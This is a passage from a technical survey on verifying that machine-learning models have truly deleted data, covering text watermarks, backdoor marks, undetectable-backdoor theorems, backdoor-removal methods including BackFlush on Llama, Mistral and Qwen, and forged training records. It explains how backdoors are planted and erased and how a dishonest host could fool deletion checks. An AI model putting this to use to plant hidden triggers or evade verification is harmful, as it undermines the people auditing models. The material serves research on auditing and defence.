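Each owner has a private key. An ordinary language model paraphrases her text, for example turning "The cat caught the rat" into "The rat was captured by the cat". Before the model chooses each word or part of a word, the method shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding words. It then slightly raises the scores of some options and lowers others, following a pattern that belongs to the key. These changes look random to anyone without the key, but the owner can use it to restore the right order and check whether the word choices follow her pattern.

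A model trained on the paraphrased text picks up some of the same preferences. After a deletion request, the owner prompts the model with material from her texts and computes a score for each answer. The score should be near zero if the model never trained on her watermarked text. Scoring an answer takes about 0.015 seconds and doesn't require special hardware or access to the model's weights.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Each of 20 subject categories represented one owner, and one category was the forget set. They then retrained the model without that category and compared the scores of deleted and retained texts. The table shows the probability that a random retained text scores higher than a random deleted one. This probability would be 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for guessing.

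| Does another owner have the same material? | WaterDrum | ROUGE (overlap with the original wording) | KnowMem (answers to questions about the text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.491 |
| Yes, paraphrased | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.450 |
| Yes, word for word | 0.957 | 0.334 | 0.492 |

ROUGE works as well as the watermark unless someone else has an identical text. In that case, the model may legitimately reproduce the deleted text, and only the watermark shows whose copy it learned from. This is a realistic problem for a news agency, whose reports often resemble a competitor's.

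WaterDrum also measures how much of the data's influence remains. When Lu and colleagues retrained models with different fractions of the forget set included, the average score rose almost in proportion to the fraction, and a straight line through zero explained between 96% and 99% of the variation. They suggest that a host and an owner could use such a score to negotiate how much deletion is enough and what compensation is due for the rest. Of the four unlearning algorithms they tried, two removed the forget set well but also removed much of the retained set's influence. The other two kept some of that influence but did not remove the forget set well.

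These results depend heavily on the watermark. With SynthID, which was designed to label a model's own output, the separation score dropped from 0.965 to 0.549.

In WaterDrum, Lu and colleagues consider a dishonest model owner who tries to lower the score without unlearning. They conclude that the measure still works if the watermark is resilient and the keys stay private. They also consider owners who exaggerate their scores, and want a trusted third party to validate the scores. They argue that Waterfall meets their requirements. But a hostile host would test the watermark's resilience, whereas the main experiments use honest retraining and ordinary unlearning algorithms.

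### Can the host see the mark?

The designs protect against different kinds of inspection:

| Mark | Can the host see it? | Can an honest user trip over it? | Does its absence say anything about unmarked data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | Yes, in the uploads | Yes | Only if the host removes all the owner's data together |
| Invisible trigger | Not by looking at the picture, though the label is wrong | Unlikely by accident, but anyone who knows the trigger can use it | As for a visible trigger |
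| Weight watermark | It receives the marked weights but cannot read the bits without the matrix | No, apart from some loss of accuracy | Very little, because the bits belong to no particular example |
| Owner's own examples | It never receives the examples, only the update | Possibly, on similar inputs | Something, if the host is honest |
| Text watermark | Not without the key | No | The mark covers every text she treated, but not the facts in it |

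A marked example with an invisible trigger can still be spotted by its wrong label, such as "teapot" on a picture of a dog. SPECTRE also found marked examples without knowing the trigger. In a federation, the server can't inspect the owners' examples because it never receives them.

Keeping a mark secret may not be enough to protect it. Krum and the median both kept the backdoor and the weight watermark out of the shared model, although neither rule checks for marks. A host can therefore block a mark without finding it. From 2022 on, researchers asked whether a host could also erase a mark that was already in the model.

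### Can an honest user trip over it?

A backdoor works for anyone who presents the trigger. In a federation, every participant downloads the same model, so a backdoor that one owner plants as a private test becomes a flaw in everyone's copy. In a hospital network, a sticker or smudge that accidentally resembled the trigger could change a diagnosis, and an attacker who learned the trigger could cause this on purpose.

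The owner's backdoor can also remain in the other participants' model after she has left and her data has been deleted. Gao and colleagues measured the backdoor's hit rate at the end of training. On handwritten digits, it was 58% when the server did nothing about the departure and between 56% and 59% after the three subtraction methods. On CIFAR10, it was about 30% in all four cases.

Merging rules that resist unusual updates remove this danger, but they also remove the mark, so a federation must either give up the backdoor test or accept the risk. A company that collects pictures centrally has no updates to merge and faces a less stark choice, but the backdoors in its model are just as real.

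Text watermarks avoid the problem because they have no trigger input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Collisions between owners were a problem for the 2020 triggers but are very unlikely with text watermarks, since Waterfall supports up to 10¹³⁰²⁷⁴ keys in theory.

### Does a missing mark say anything about the other data?

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They measured the model's performance on the markers and on all the departing owner's data for several rounds before and after unlearning. The two measurements changed together for every kind of marker except the backdoor. But the server in this comparison retrained from scratch, so the result doesn't cover a host that removes only the mark.

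*SMS* tries to tie the mark to the genuine data. The owner blends a faint "seed" into her genuine samples and leaves the labels correct. The host trains the model to do its normal task and also to reconstruct each input, including the seed. The owner then trains a small classifier to recognise her seed in the reconstructions. On CIFAR10, the classifier found the seed 97.7% of the time before retraining and never afterwards. A backdoor in separate samples stayed at 100% because the deletion request covered only some of the genuine samples, so an owner relying on that backdoor would have accused an honest host.

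Seeds are harder to hide than triggers because no wrong label pushes the model to learn them. At v = 0.2, the classifier recognised only 65.7% of the seeds. The host also has to agree to the second task, which made training on CIFAR10 about 40% slower than with no test.

*SMS* argues that a vanished seed is strong evidence because the model has to store almost the whole picture to reconstruct it, and far more than a label. The argument uses entropy, a measure of information, and splits the content of a seeded picture into two parts:

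H(xₛ) ≈ H(x) + H(s | x),

where H(x) is the information in the original picture and H(s | x) is what the seed adds. This shows that the model stores a lot, but not that the two parts have to disappear together. A model could lose the small second term and keep the large first one. *SMS* assumes that the host trains honestly and cheats only when it should unlearn, and it concedes that a hostile server could erase the seed while leaving the rest of the sample intact.

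Text watermarks have a similar gap. Waterfall rewords text while deliberately preserving its meaning, so its score measures the model's phrasing rather than the information the model retains. If a newspaper's watermark disappears, the model may still be able to output facts that only that newspaper reported.

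## 2022 to 2026: whether a hidden signal can be erased without being found

How hard a mark is to detect doesn't determine how hard it is to remove. Soap, for example, removes germs that nobody can see. Most designs from 2022 to 2025 made marks harder to detect, which only helps against a host that has to find a mark before it can remove it.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The theory of undetectable backdoors starts from a different threat, in which the company that trains the model also plants the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but altered applications are so rare in that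 data that the check will miss the backdoor.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the black-box version of the definition, the detector can only query the model. In the white-box version, it also sees the weights and the training data.

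| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Anyone efficient who can only send queries | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | Models trained with that one algorithm | Anyone efficient, even with the weights and training data | The "continuous learning with errors" problem is hard |
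| Random ReLU network (2022) | Networks with one hidden layer | The same | The "sparse PCA" problem is hard |
| Random first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Anyone, whatever their computing power, except for a small advantage | None |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. In the first construction, the model changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. In the two white-box constructions, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

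*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the second construction and uses statistical tests to compare the weights and answers of clean and backdoored models. It does not implement the hardness reduction, the argument that connects undetectability to the hard problem. Tests cannot replace that argument, because a detector might use a test that nobody has tried.

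The fourth construction comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their Theorem 7 has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix A that compresses n input numbers to m and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

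The trainer picks a secret pattern z, made of +1s and −1s, and draws A in such a way that A·z is almost zero. Adding z to any input x then hardly changes the output, because

A·(x + z) = A·x + A·z ≈ A·x.

This backdoor makes two distinct inputs look the same to the model, rather than forcing a label as the yellow square does.

The theorem gives two guarantees. First, the honest and backdoored models, weights included, are at most about √(m/n) apart in total variation distance, which limits how well any test can separate them. For a layer that compresses 1,000,000 numbers to 100, this bound is 1%, so someone shown one model could guess which kind it is correctly at most 50.5% of the time, ignoring constants and logarithms. Second, outsiders cannot produce such near-collisions themselves. The trainer's advantage over them grows roughly like 2^(n/m), divided by a factor for the distortion in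 the later layers. Only the second guarantee assumes that certain lattice problems, the kind behind much of post-quantum cryptography, are hard.

Bogdanov and colleagues also ran small experiments with n = 100 and m = 10. The planted pattern gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms only got the length down to 0.03. They concede that at such tiny values the two kinds of model become statistically distinguishable, although there may be no efficient test that separates them. Their demonstration on pictures of clothing compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the first guarantee means little for a network of that size.

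None of the four constructions gives a data owner an undetectable mark, because whoever trains the model plants the backdoor, and an owner usually supplies only data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods can find the poisoned examples. Sommer and colleagues tried one such method, SPECTRE, against private backdoors.

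The theorems also guarantee much less about removal than about detection. The 2022 paper shows that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, but leaves open whether its white-box constructions can. The 2026 backdoor depends on a near-perfect cancellation among the weights of the first layer, which training never changes, and the theorem does not cover a model if somebody changes that layer later.

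Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use, in which the trainer reveals z to prove who made the model. A checker needs only two queries, one with an input of zeros and one with z. The check would establish where a model came from but not whether data had been deleted from it, because an honestly retrained model with the same first layer would also pass.

### Cleaning a model without finding the mark

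Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, ask whether a user can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, an analogy they take from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. Their method comes from an older idea in computer science.

Suppose a calculator gets 15% of all sums wrong, and nobody knows which. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the calculator work out x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. (The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock, so that u hides x and y.) The three steps use random-looking inputs, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user finding out which sums are faulty.

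A cleaner for machine-learning models does something similar. It sends queries to the suspect model and must produce a "canonical" result, meaning one that is almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model it started from. It makes no assumption about how somebody may have tampered with the model. All the assumptions concern the correct answers and the distribution of the inputs, which has to be uniform in each of these theorems:

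| Theorem | Correct answers must be close to | What the cleaner uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes/no features | Queries and fresh labelled samples | A complete clean model |
| 7.1 | A linear function of n features | Queries only, in a number that does not depend on n | Single answers, with an error up to about 20n times the suspect model's usual error |
| 7.7 | A linear function plus harmless noise | Queries and fresh labelled samples | Single answers with no systematic bias, and an error that grows by about n^0.9 |
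| 7.12 | A polynomial of degree d | Queries only, in proportion to d | Single answers, with an error that grows by a factor of the order of (nd²)^d |

In the linear case, the cleaner picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, runs the model on those points, and extends the line through the outputs to get a clean answer. It never runs the model on the suspicious input itself. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect random ones, and repeating the process and taking the median removes the exceptions. The method can work where an earlier suggestion, adding random noise to the input, may fail, because noise only produces nearby inputs and a backdoor can affect all of those.

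For Theorem 6.3, one writes a function of yes/no features as a weighted sum of parities, terms that depend only on whether an even or odd number of certain features are "no". The function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The suspect model and the true τ-heavy function both have a squared error of at most (τ/6)², so none of their weights can differ by more than τ/3.
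2. A term that belongs in the function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model. A term that doesn't belong has at most τ/3.
3. The cleaner lists the terms above this gap and estimates their weights afresh from new samples.

The suspect model contributes only the list, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list.

The theorem requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate. For example, a decision tree of depth 10 over 1,024 yes/no features falls within the theorem with τ = 2/1,024. In the version for yes/no labels, the suspect model's error rate can then be at most (τ/12)², or about one input in 38 million. Photo services and language models have far higher error rates, and nobody has shown that their correct answers have the structure the theorem requires.

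A universal cleaner is also impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Feldman which implies that querying a model gives no real advantage over learning from random samples unless one makes assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. Without such assumptions, cleaning would be as hard as training a new model.

The strongest version of this result is reassuring for deletion tests, because the cleaner removes the data's other influence along with the mark. Suppose a host runs its old model through a cleaner of the kind in Theorem 6.3, using fresh samples that include none of the owner's data. The result would be almost identical to what the same cleaner would produce from a model retrained without her data, so it would count as real deletion by the with-and-without comparison. The linear and polynomial cleaners are weaker in this respect because the suspect model can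 still influence where an answer falls within the margin of error. Mark-only deletion is therefore a risk of selective cleaners, which remove the mark and leave the rest of the model much as it was.

### When a mark shares directions with the task

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers. A mark occupies a *subspace* if its effect on the weights or on these numbers lies along a small set of directions. If the model doesn't use those directions for its ordinary tasks, removing them doesn't harm its performance.

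A linear model illustrates what happens if they do overlap. (It is an illustration only, since real networks are not linear.) Let t be the direction the model needs for its task and m the direction of the mark, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The weights are

w = a·t + c·m,

where a and c are the strengths of the task and the mark. Taking out everything that points along m leaves

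w′ = a·(t − cos θ · m).

The mark is gone, however strong it was. The squared length of what remains is a²·sin²θ, so a share sin²θ of the task signal survives:

| Angle between mark and task | Share of the task signal that survives |
|---|---|
| 90° | 100% |
| 60° | 75% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 30° | 25% |

A host can remove a mark that is orthogonal to the task without hurting the model's performance. The closer the mark lies to ordinary features, the more removing it hurts performance, whether or not the host knows where the mark is.

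This kind of removal also overshoots. An input along m scores a·cos θ + c on the marked model, a·cos θ on a model that never had the mark, and zero after the removal. The model therefore reacts to the trigger less than an honestly retrained model would, and an owner who checks only for too many hits won't notice.

In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) measured angles like these in networks trained on CIFAR10 pictures. Yu used four triggers: a small patch (BadNets), a second picture blended over the first (Blended), a wave pattern (SIG) and a slight warping (WaNet). The average angle between the trigger's directions and those the network used for the target label was between 3.1° and 7.5°. Yu then used clean and triggered versions of the same pictures to locate the trigger's directions and removed them from the network's internal activity, choosing the best setting for each trigger.

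| Trigger | Average angle | Trigger still works after removal | Overall accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.5° | 13.9% | 1.9 |
| WaNet | 3.5° | 68.3% | 2.3 |
| Blended | 3.1° | 88.8% | 2.0 |
| SIG | 4.4° | 94.1% | 0.8 |

These results only partly fit the linear illustration. At 7.5°, the formula would leave just 1.7% of the task signal, but the real networks lost about two points of accuracy or less. One likely reason is that a network with ten labels can use many other directions. Three of the four triggers also survived even though Yu knew exactly what they were.

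Yu attributes this to the scores that the network gives each label. Removing a direction lowers the target label's score and may raise a competitor's. The answer changes only if these two shifts together exceed the target's original lead, and for most triggers they did not. The larger the average gap between the lead and the shifts, the less often the answer changed, with a correlation of −0.98. Two marks that both work 99% of the time can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist removal, and an owner who sees only the labels cannot tell them apart.

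### Tying the mark to the task on purpose

In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) tried to create this overlap deliberately. They wanted a company's watermark to appear in any copy that a thief makes by sending ordinary inputs to the company's model and training a new model on the answers.

Ordinary watermarks usually don't carry over to a copy of the model trained on ordinary inputs. In a small example, the model receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. Its watermark is to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1. A copy trained on ordinary inputs learns the sum almost perfectly but loses the watermark, because no ordinary input contains a −1. Larger networks have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units on handwritten digits, some of which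 carried a white square. The marked digits activated different and fewer units than the ordinary ones, so the network had in effect split into a large part for digits and a small part for the square.

Their remedy adds a term to the training objective, the soft nearest neighbour loss:

−(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

Here, xᵢ is the network's internal representation of example i, j runs over the other examples in the same group (marked or ordinary), k runs over all the other examples, and T sets how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. The value is low when the groups form separate clusters and high when they mix. Training raises the value, so the network has to use the same units for marked and ordinary examples.

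Across image and speech datasets, stolen copies still gave the chosen answer on more than 38% of entangled watermarks on average, compared with less than 10% for the best earlier method. The company could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and its own model lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. Jia and colleagues also report that existing defences against backdoors did not work on these marks.

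A deletion test is a harder setting because the host has the weights and all the retained data with their correct labels, while the thief has only the answers to queries. If removing the mark damages the model, the host may be able to repair it by training it further on the retained data. In the linear illustration, this training would push the weights back towards a·t. That would restore the task signal and also remove the trace of the overshoot, because the reaction to the trigger would return to a·cos θ, the value an honestly retrained model would show.

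Entanglement can still be useful if the repair takes a lot of computing. Full retraining on the retained data always removes the mark and is also the honest way to comply, so entanglement can never make erasing a mark take more computing than honest deletion. But a host that cheats only to save computing has no reason to do so once erasing the mark takes about as much as retraining. A host that wants to keep the value of the owner's data would still do the repair.

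The other difficulty is that somebody has to add the extra term to the training objective. In a federation, an owner could add it on her own machine, though other owners' updates might dilute the result. An owner who only uploads photos would need the host's cooperation. From 2024 on, other researchers developed marks tied to genuine samples, which serve the same goal through the data rather than the training objective.

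### What backdoor removal can do in 2026

In the 2020 trials of private backdoors, Neural Cleanse left the triggers working at least two-thirds of the time. Newer methods leave far less.

Yu's own method, InstantForget, leaves the weights unchanged and acts only while the model is running. It flags inputs that produce unusual internal activity compared with clean data, and moves that activity towards a neutral average. On CIFAR10, it lowered the average success rate of the four triggers from 99.5% to 7.1%. Three of them almost stopped working, but WaNet still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

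The method reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 95.4% to 89.2%, and on clean pictures of the target label from 96.9% to 84.7%, partly because it also flags nearly a tenth of ordinary inputs. On brain scans and chest X-rays, it stopped every trigger that Yu tried and left accuracy at about 87%. It failed on two of eight network designs because it could no longer distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. It also failed completely when the person planting the backdoor had trained the model to resist the method, with the triggers still working 99.6% of the time.

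As with the undetectable backdoors, that resistance requires control over training. In the main trials, 10% of the training data carried a trigger. Most owners could contribute much less, so their marks would probably be weaker from the start.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) observe that teaching a language model harmless extra material and then making it unlearn that material also erases older backdoors. The method they build on this works without knowledge of the trigger or the response it produces. One variant uses gradient ascent to increase the model's error on the extra material. The other turns the model's internal representations of that material away from their original direction.

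Rachapudi and colleagues compared both with seven other defences on Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here simple stories, so lower is better. The last three columns are for Mistral.

| Defence | Trigger success: Mistral / Llama / Qwen | Clean accuracy | Perplexity | Ownership watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% / 93.3% / 98.5% | 98.3% | 5.7 | kept |
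| SANDE | 47.1% / 49.0% / 57.2% | 99.2% | 9.2 | lost |
| W2SDefense | 44.4% / 60.0% / 50.1% | 89.1% | 11.6 | lost |
| Information Conflicts | 35.8% / 50.1% / 43.1% | 98.5% | 8.4 | lost |
| BEEAR | 30.5% / 33.5% / 30.0% | 91.0% | 10.6 | kept |
| Fine-Mixing | 27.8% / 27.1% / 35.1% | 80.6% | 16.1 | lost |
| Model-Merging | 20.2% / 25.1% / 27.2% | 99.0% | 15.1 | lost |
| Locphylax | 13.3% / 27.1% / 22.9% | 98.1% | 10.6 | kept |
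| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4% / 2.1% / 2.3% | 99.7% | 10.5 | lost |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0% / 0.8% / 0.7% | 98.6% | 6.4 | kept |

The rotation variant removes nearly all of the backdoor at little cost. Both variants keep training on ordinary data throughout, which may be why clean accuracy holds up, and this is the kind of repair that limits what entanglement can achieve. (The paper gives conflicting sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, so it is unclear how far the result extends to large ones.)

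The last column matters most for deletion tests. The watermark in these trials is a secret trigger with a fixed response, and Rachapudi and colleagues stress that it works through the same mechanism as a backdoor. Yet the rotation variant removed the backdoor and kept the watermark. They attribute this to the variant's gentler updates, but they also assume that the watermark can withstand fine-tuning and editing. An owner's mark enters through altered training examples, as the backdoors did, so it is more likely to be removed as they were than to survive as the watermark did.

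BackFlush also includes a way to tell whether a model has a backdoor. A model that already has one learns another more easily, so its error on new trigger examples starts out lower than a clean model's. In trials on a small Llama model, this difference appeared whether there was one backdoor or nine. The test can detect a backdoor without identifying it, but it requires a clean model for comparison.

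### Making the test harder to pass

Both 2026 papers treat backdoors as attacks, and neither includes a deletion request. Their figures still show where an owner's test is weakest, and the owner causes some of these weaknesses herself.

One is her choice of test pictures. In the example with ten labels, a tenth of the answers were "teapot" by chance, and she accused the host at ten hits out of 30. If a mark still works 27.7% of the time, like WaNet under InstantForget, the host would pass 69% of the time. If the test pictures are a fair mix, most of the chance hits come from pictures that do show teapots. If she leaves these out, q might fall to about 1%, and four hits would be enough to accuse the host at the same false accusation rate. The host would then pass only 2% of the time. This doesn't help against BackFlush, which brings the trigger close to the chance rate.

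She can also plant several kinds of mark, since defences don't affect all of them equally. She would then accuse the host if any mark survives, rather than judge deletion by the weakest mark, as Sommer and colleagues suggested. To keep the overall false accusation rate at 0.001 with four marks, she allows each test a quarter of that, and with q at 1% the cut-off stays at four hits. But each trigger needs enough marked examples of its own, and a collision between any one of them and another owner's trigger is now enough to cause a false accusation.

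Damage to the model is another possible clue. InstantForget lowered accuracy on the target label by 12 points, and deleting one person's photos should rarely do that. If the service becomes worse at recognising real teapots just after the owner asks for deletion, she has reason to ask for an explanation. This evidence is weak, because the host may have changed the model for other reasons and further training can hide the damage.

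Access to the weights would help against InstantForget, which leaves them unchanged and alters only the model's answers, so the mark is still in the model. A verifier who runs the submitted weights without the host's software would see the trigger work as before. The same check would find nothing with BackFlush, because it changes the weights.

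## 2022 to 2026: training records, hardware and cryptographic proofs

A verifier who has the weights can check whether a mark is still in them, but not how the host produced them. The alternative is to make the host prove what it computed. Such a proof would cover all of the owner's data, marked or not, so it could also help people whose pictures a scraper collected years ago. But the verifier would need much more from the host than answers to queries.

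### Training records and replay checks

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the host takes a *batch* of b examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on them:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(xᵢ; wₜ), summed over the batch.

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on example xᵢ, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A *training record* lists the weights, batch and update rule for every step. Jia and colleagues, who also designed the entangled watermarks, introduced these records so that a company could show it had trained a model itself.

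Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a record could also prove deletion. The host would retrain without the forget set and hand over the record. The verifier would then run a *replay check*, which means recomputing the recorded steps and comparing the results with the recorded weights. Xue and colleagues give two conditions for each step:

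‖wₜ − gₜ(wₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ ε and dₜ ∩ D_f = ∅,

where gₜ is the update rule, dₜ the batch and D_f the forget set. The recomputed weights must be within a tolerance ε of the recorded ones, and the batch must contain nothing from the forget set. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, add that the record has to start from random weights. If it started from the old model, every step could pass and the influence of the owner's photos would still be there.

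The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software for graphics processors (GPUs) often chooses the fastest order while it runs, so an honest host and a careful verifier will usually get slightly different weights.

Records also take up a lot of space. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, and saving it after each of 10,000 steps would take 140 TB. The host can save it less often, but the verifier then has to recompute longer stretches of training.

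### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a Lego castle built from blocks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical blocks and the builder used only one. If the owner of the used block asks for it back, the builder could return the other one and leave the castle as it is, and nobody could tell from the castle whose block is in it.

Something similar can happen in training, because each step depends only on the average over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Training with a certain photo can therefore produce nearly the same weights as training without it. If deletion means that the weights could have come from training without the photo, the same model can count both as having learned from the photo and as having forgotten it.

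Thudi and colleagues call a record valid for a dataset if every step passes the replay check with batches from that dataset. A dataset D′ *forges* a dataset D if every exact record for D has a counterpart that is valid for D′ and has the same weights at every step. If D′ is D without the owner's photos, and D′ forges D, the host's old weights already pass the replay check for a dataset that excludes her photos. When the tolerance is zero, two datasets forge each other if and only if training on them can produce the same sequences of weights.

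They also prove that forging becomes likely when batches are very large. Suppose the updates from single examples vary around their mean with variance σ². An average over b examples then has variance σ²/b, and by Chebyshev's inequality it is ε or more away from the mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Two independently drawn batches therefore give updates within 2ε of each other with probability at least

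(1 − σ²/(bε²))²,

which approaches 1 as b grows. Practical batches can be a long way from this limit. If σ is 0.01, the formula guarantees nothing for a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁶ until a batch has more than 100 million examples.

The experiments suggest much smaller batches can be enough. They used LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, and removed one example from the record. With batches of 1,000, other examples reproduced the recorded steps with an error of about 10⁻⁶. When the substitutes came from a pool of only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. These figures are for sampled steps, not complete records, and leave out hardware noise.

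Training records work better for proving ownership than for proving deletion, because a thief has only the finished model and would have to invent the whole history. A dishonest host already has a genuine record and needs to disguise only the steps that used the deleted data. A replay check can therefore show that a record is plausible, but not that it is true.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is a property of the procedure and that nobody can verify it by inspecting the weights, or even the full sequence of weights. A host can claim only that it ran a particular algorithm, and someone else must be able to check that claim. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can pass both replay checks and backdoor checks. Xue and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that existing verification methods are vulnerable to deception.

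### How much error to tolerate

Whether forged records are a practical threat depends on how their errors compare with honest ones. Suliman and colleagues measured honest replay errors on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. The table gives approximate values for the digit network with batches of 100:

| How the host trained and the verifier recomputed | Largest honest error |
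|---|---|
| Standard precision, same type of GPU | 10⁻⁸ |
| Standard precision, different GPUs | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed order of operations, same type of GPU | 0 |
| Fixed order of operations, different GPUs | 10⁻⁶ |
| Low precision (the bfloat16 number format) | 10⁻⁵ |

They then tested the known forgeries. When these replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error, or 100 times larger in bfloat16. A verifier who has measured the honest errors would easily notice the difference.

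The margin is less reliable when only one example in a batch changes. In that case, the forgery's error was between ten and nearly 100,000 times the honest error, depending on the example and the stage of training, and in bfloat16 the two errors were sometimes about equal. A forger still has to succeed in every pass through the data, because the example comes up once in each. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries cannot fool an informed verifier. That conclusion is more reassuring for a hospital that withdraws its whole archive than for someone with 100 photos among millions, because few batches will contain more than one of her photos.

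Setting the tolerance involves the same trade-off as setting the cut-off in a backdoor test. Suppose a verifier finds errors of 10⁻⁸ on her own GPU and uses that as the limit. An honest host that trained on another type of GPU with a fixed order of operations could have an error of 10⁻⁶, and she would falsely accuse it. But if she raises the limit to 10⁻⁶, she might accept substituted data, for which Thudi and colleagues reported errors of that size, although their batches were ten times larger. Baluta and colleagues want no tolerance, which is feasible if the verifier has the original software, hardware and random seeds. Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic as a general rule, though perhaps necessary for medical models.

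Better forgeries may also exist. Infinitely many batches of arbitrary numbers can produce the same gradient, but a real picture must have pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid substitute with exactly the same gradient is computationally infeasible, even for simple models. Even if they are right, that infeasibility gives no protection if another user has uploaded an identical photo.

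### Checking a random part of the record

Recomputing everything is expensive, so a verifier may prefer to check a sample. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, developed such a check for scientists who verify each other's training runs. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a short code computed from all the saved checkpoints, which makes it impossible to change them unnoticed. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will recompute. If a share s of the segments is entirely made up, checking k of them catches at least one with probability

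1 − (1 − s)ᵏ or more.

| Share made up | Chance of catching it with 5 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 4 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 1% | 5% | 230 |

Checking a random sample of steps is thus a good way to expose a host that never retrained, but a poor way to find a few altered steps. Recomputing the steps that originally used the owner's photos would be more efficient, but the host must have committed to the original record before she asked for deletion. An early commitment would also make it suspicious if the "retrained" model went through exactly the same weights as the old one. Thudi and colleagues doubt that such rules can exclude every forged record, though they don't claim that this is impossible.

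In SciCheck, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. The spot check itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The system rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, whereas Sommer and colleagues allowed at most 0.1% false accusations in their backdoor test, so a regulator would probably want a version that rejects fewer honest runs.

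### Retraining inside protected hardware

Special hardware can provide evidence about a computation while it is running. An *enclave* is a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine and from whoever runs it. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program and data in the enclave. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) have the host train and retrain the model in an enclave based on Intel's SGX technology.

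Their protocol has two phases. In the setup phase, the host proves to the owner that the model it uses learned from her data, so that the host cannot later delete the data from a decoy model instead. In the deletion phase, the host proves that it correctly removed the data from this model and that new predictions come from the updated model.

The method builds on Bourtoule and colleagues' sharded training. Each shard of the data consists of slices, which the host adds one at a time, saving a sub-model after each. If the owner's photo is in the second-to-last slice, the host retrains only the last two sub-models in that shard. According to Weng and colleagues, sharded training makes deletion 2.45 to 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch.

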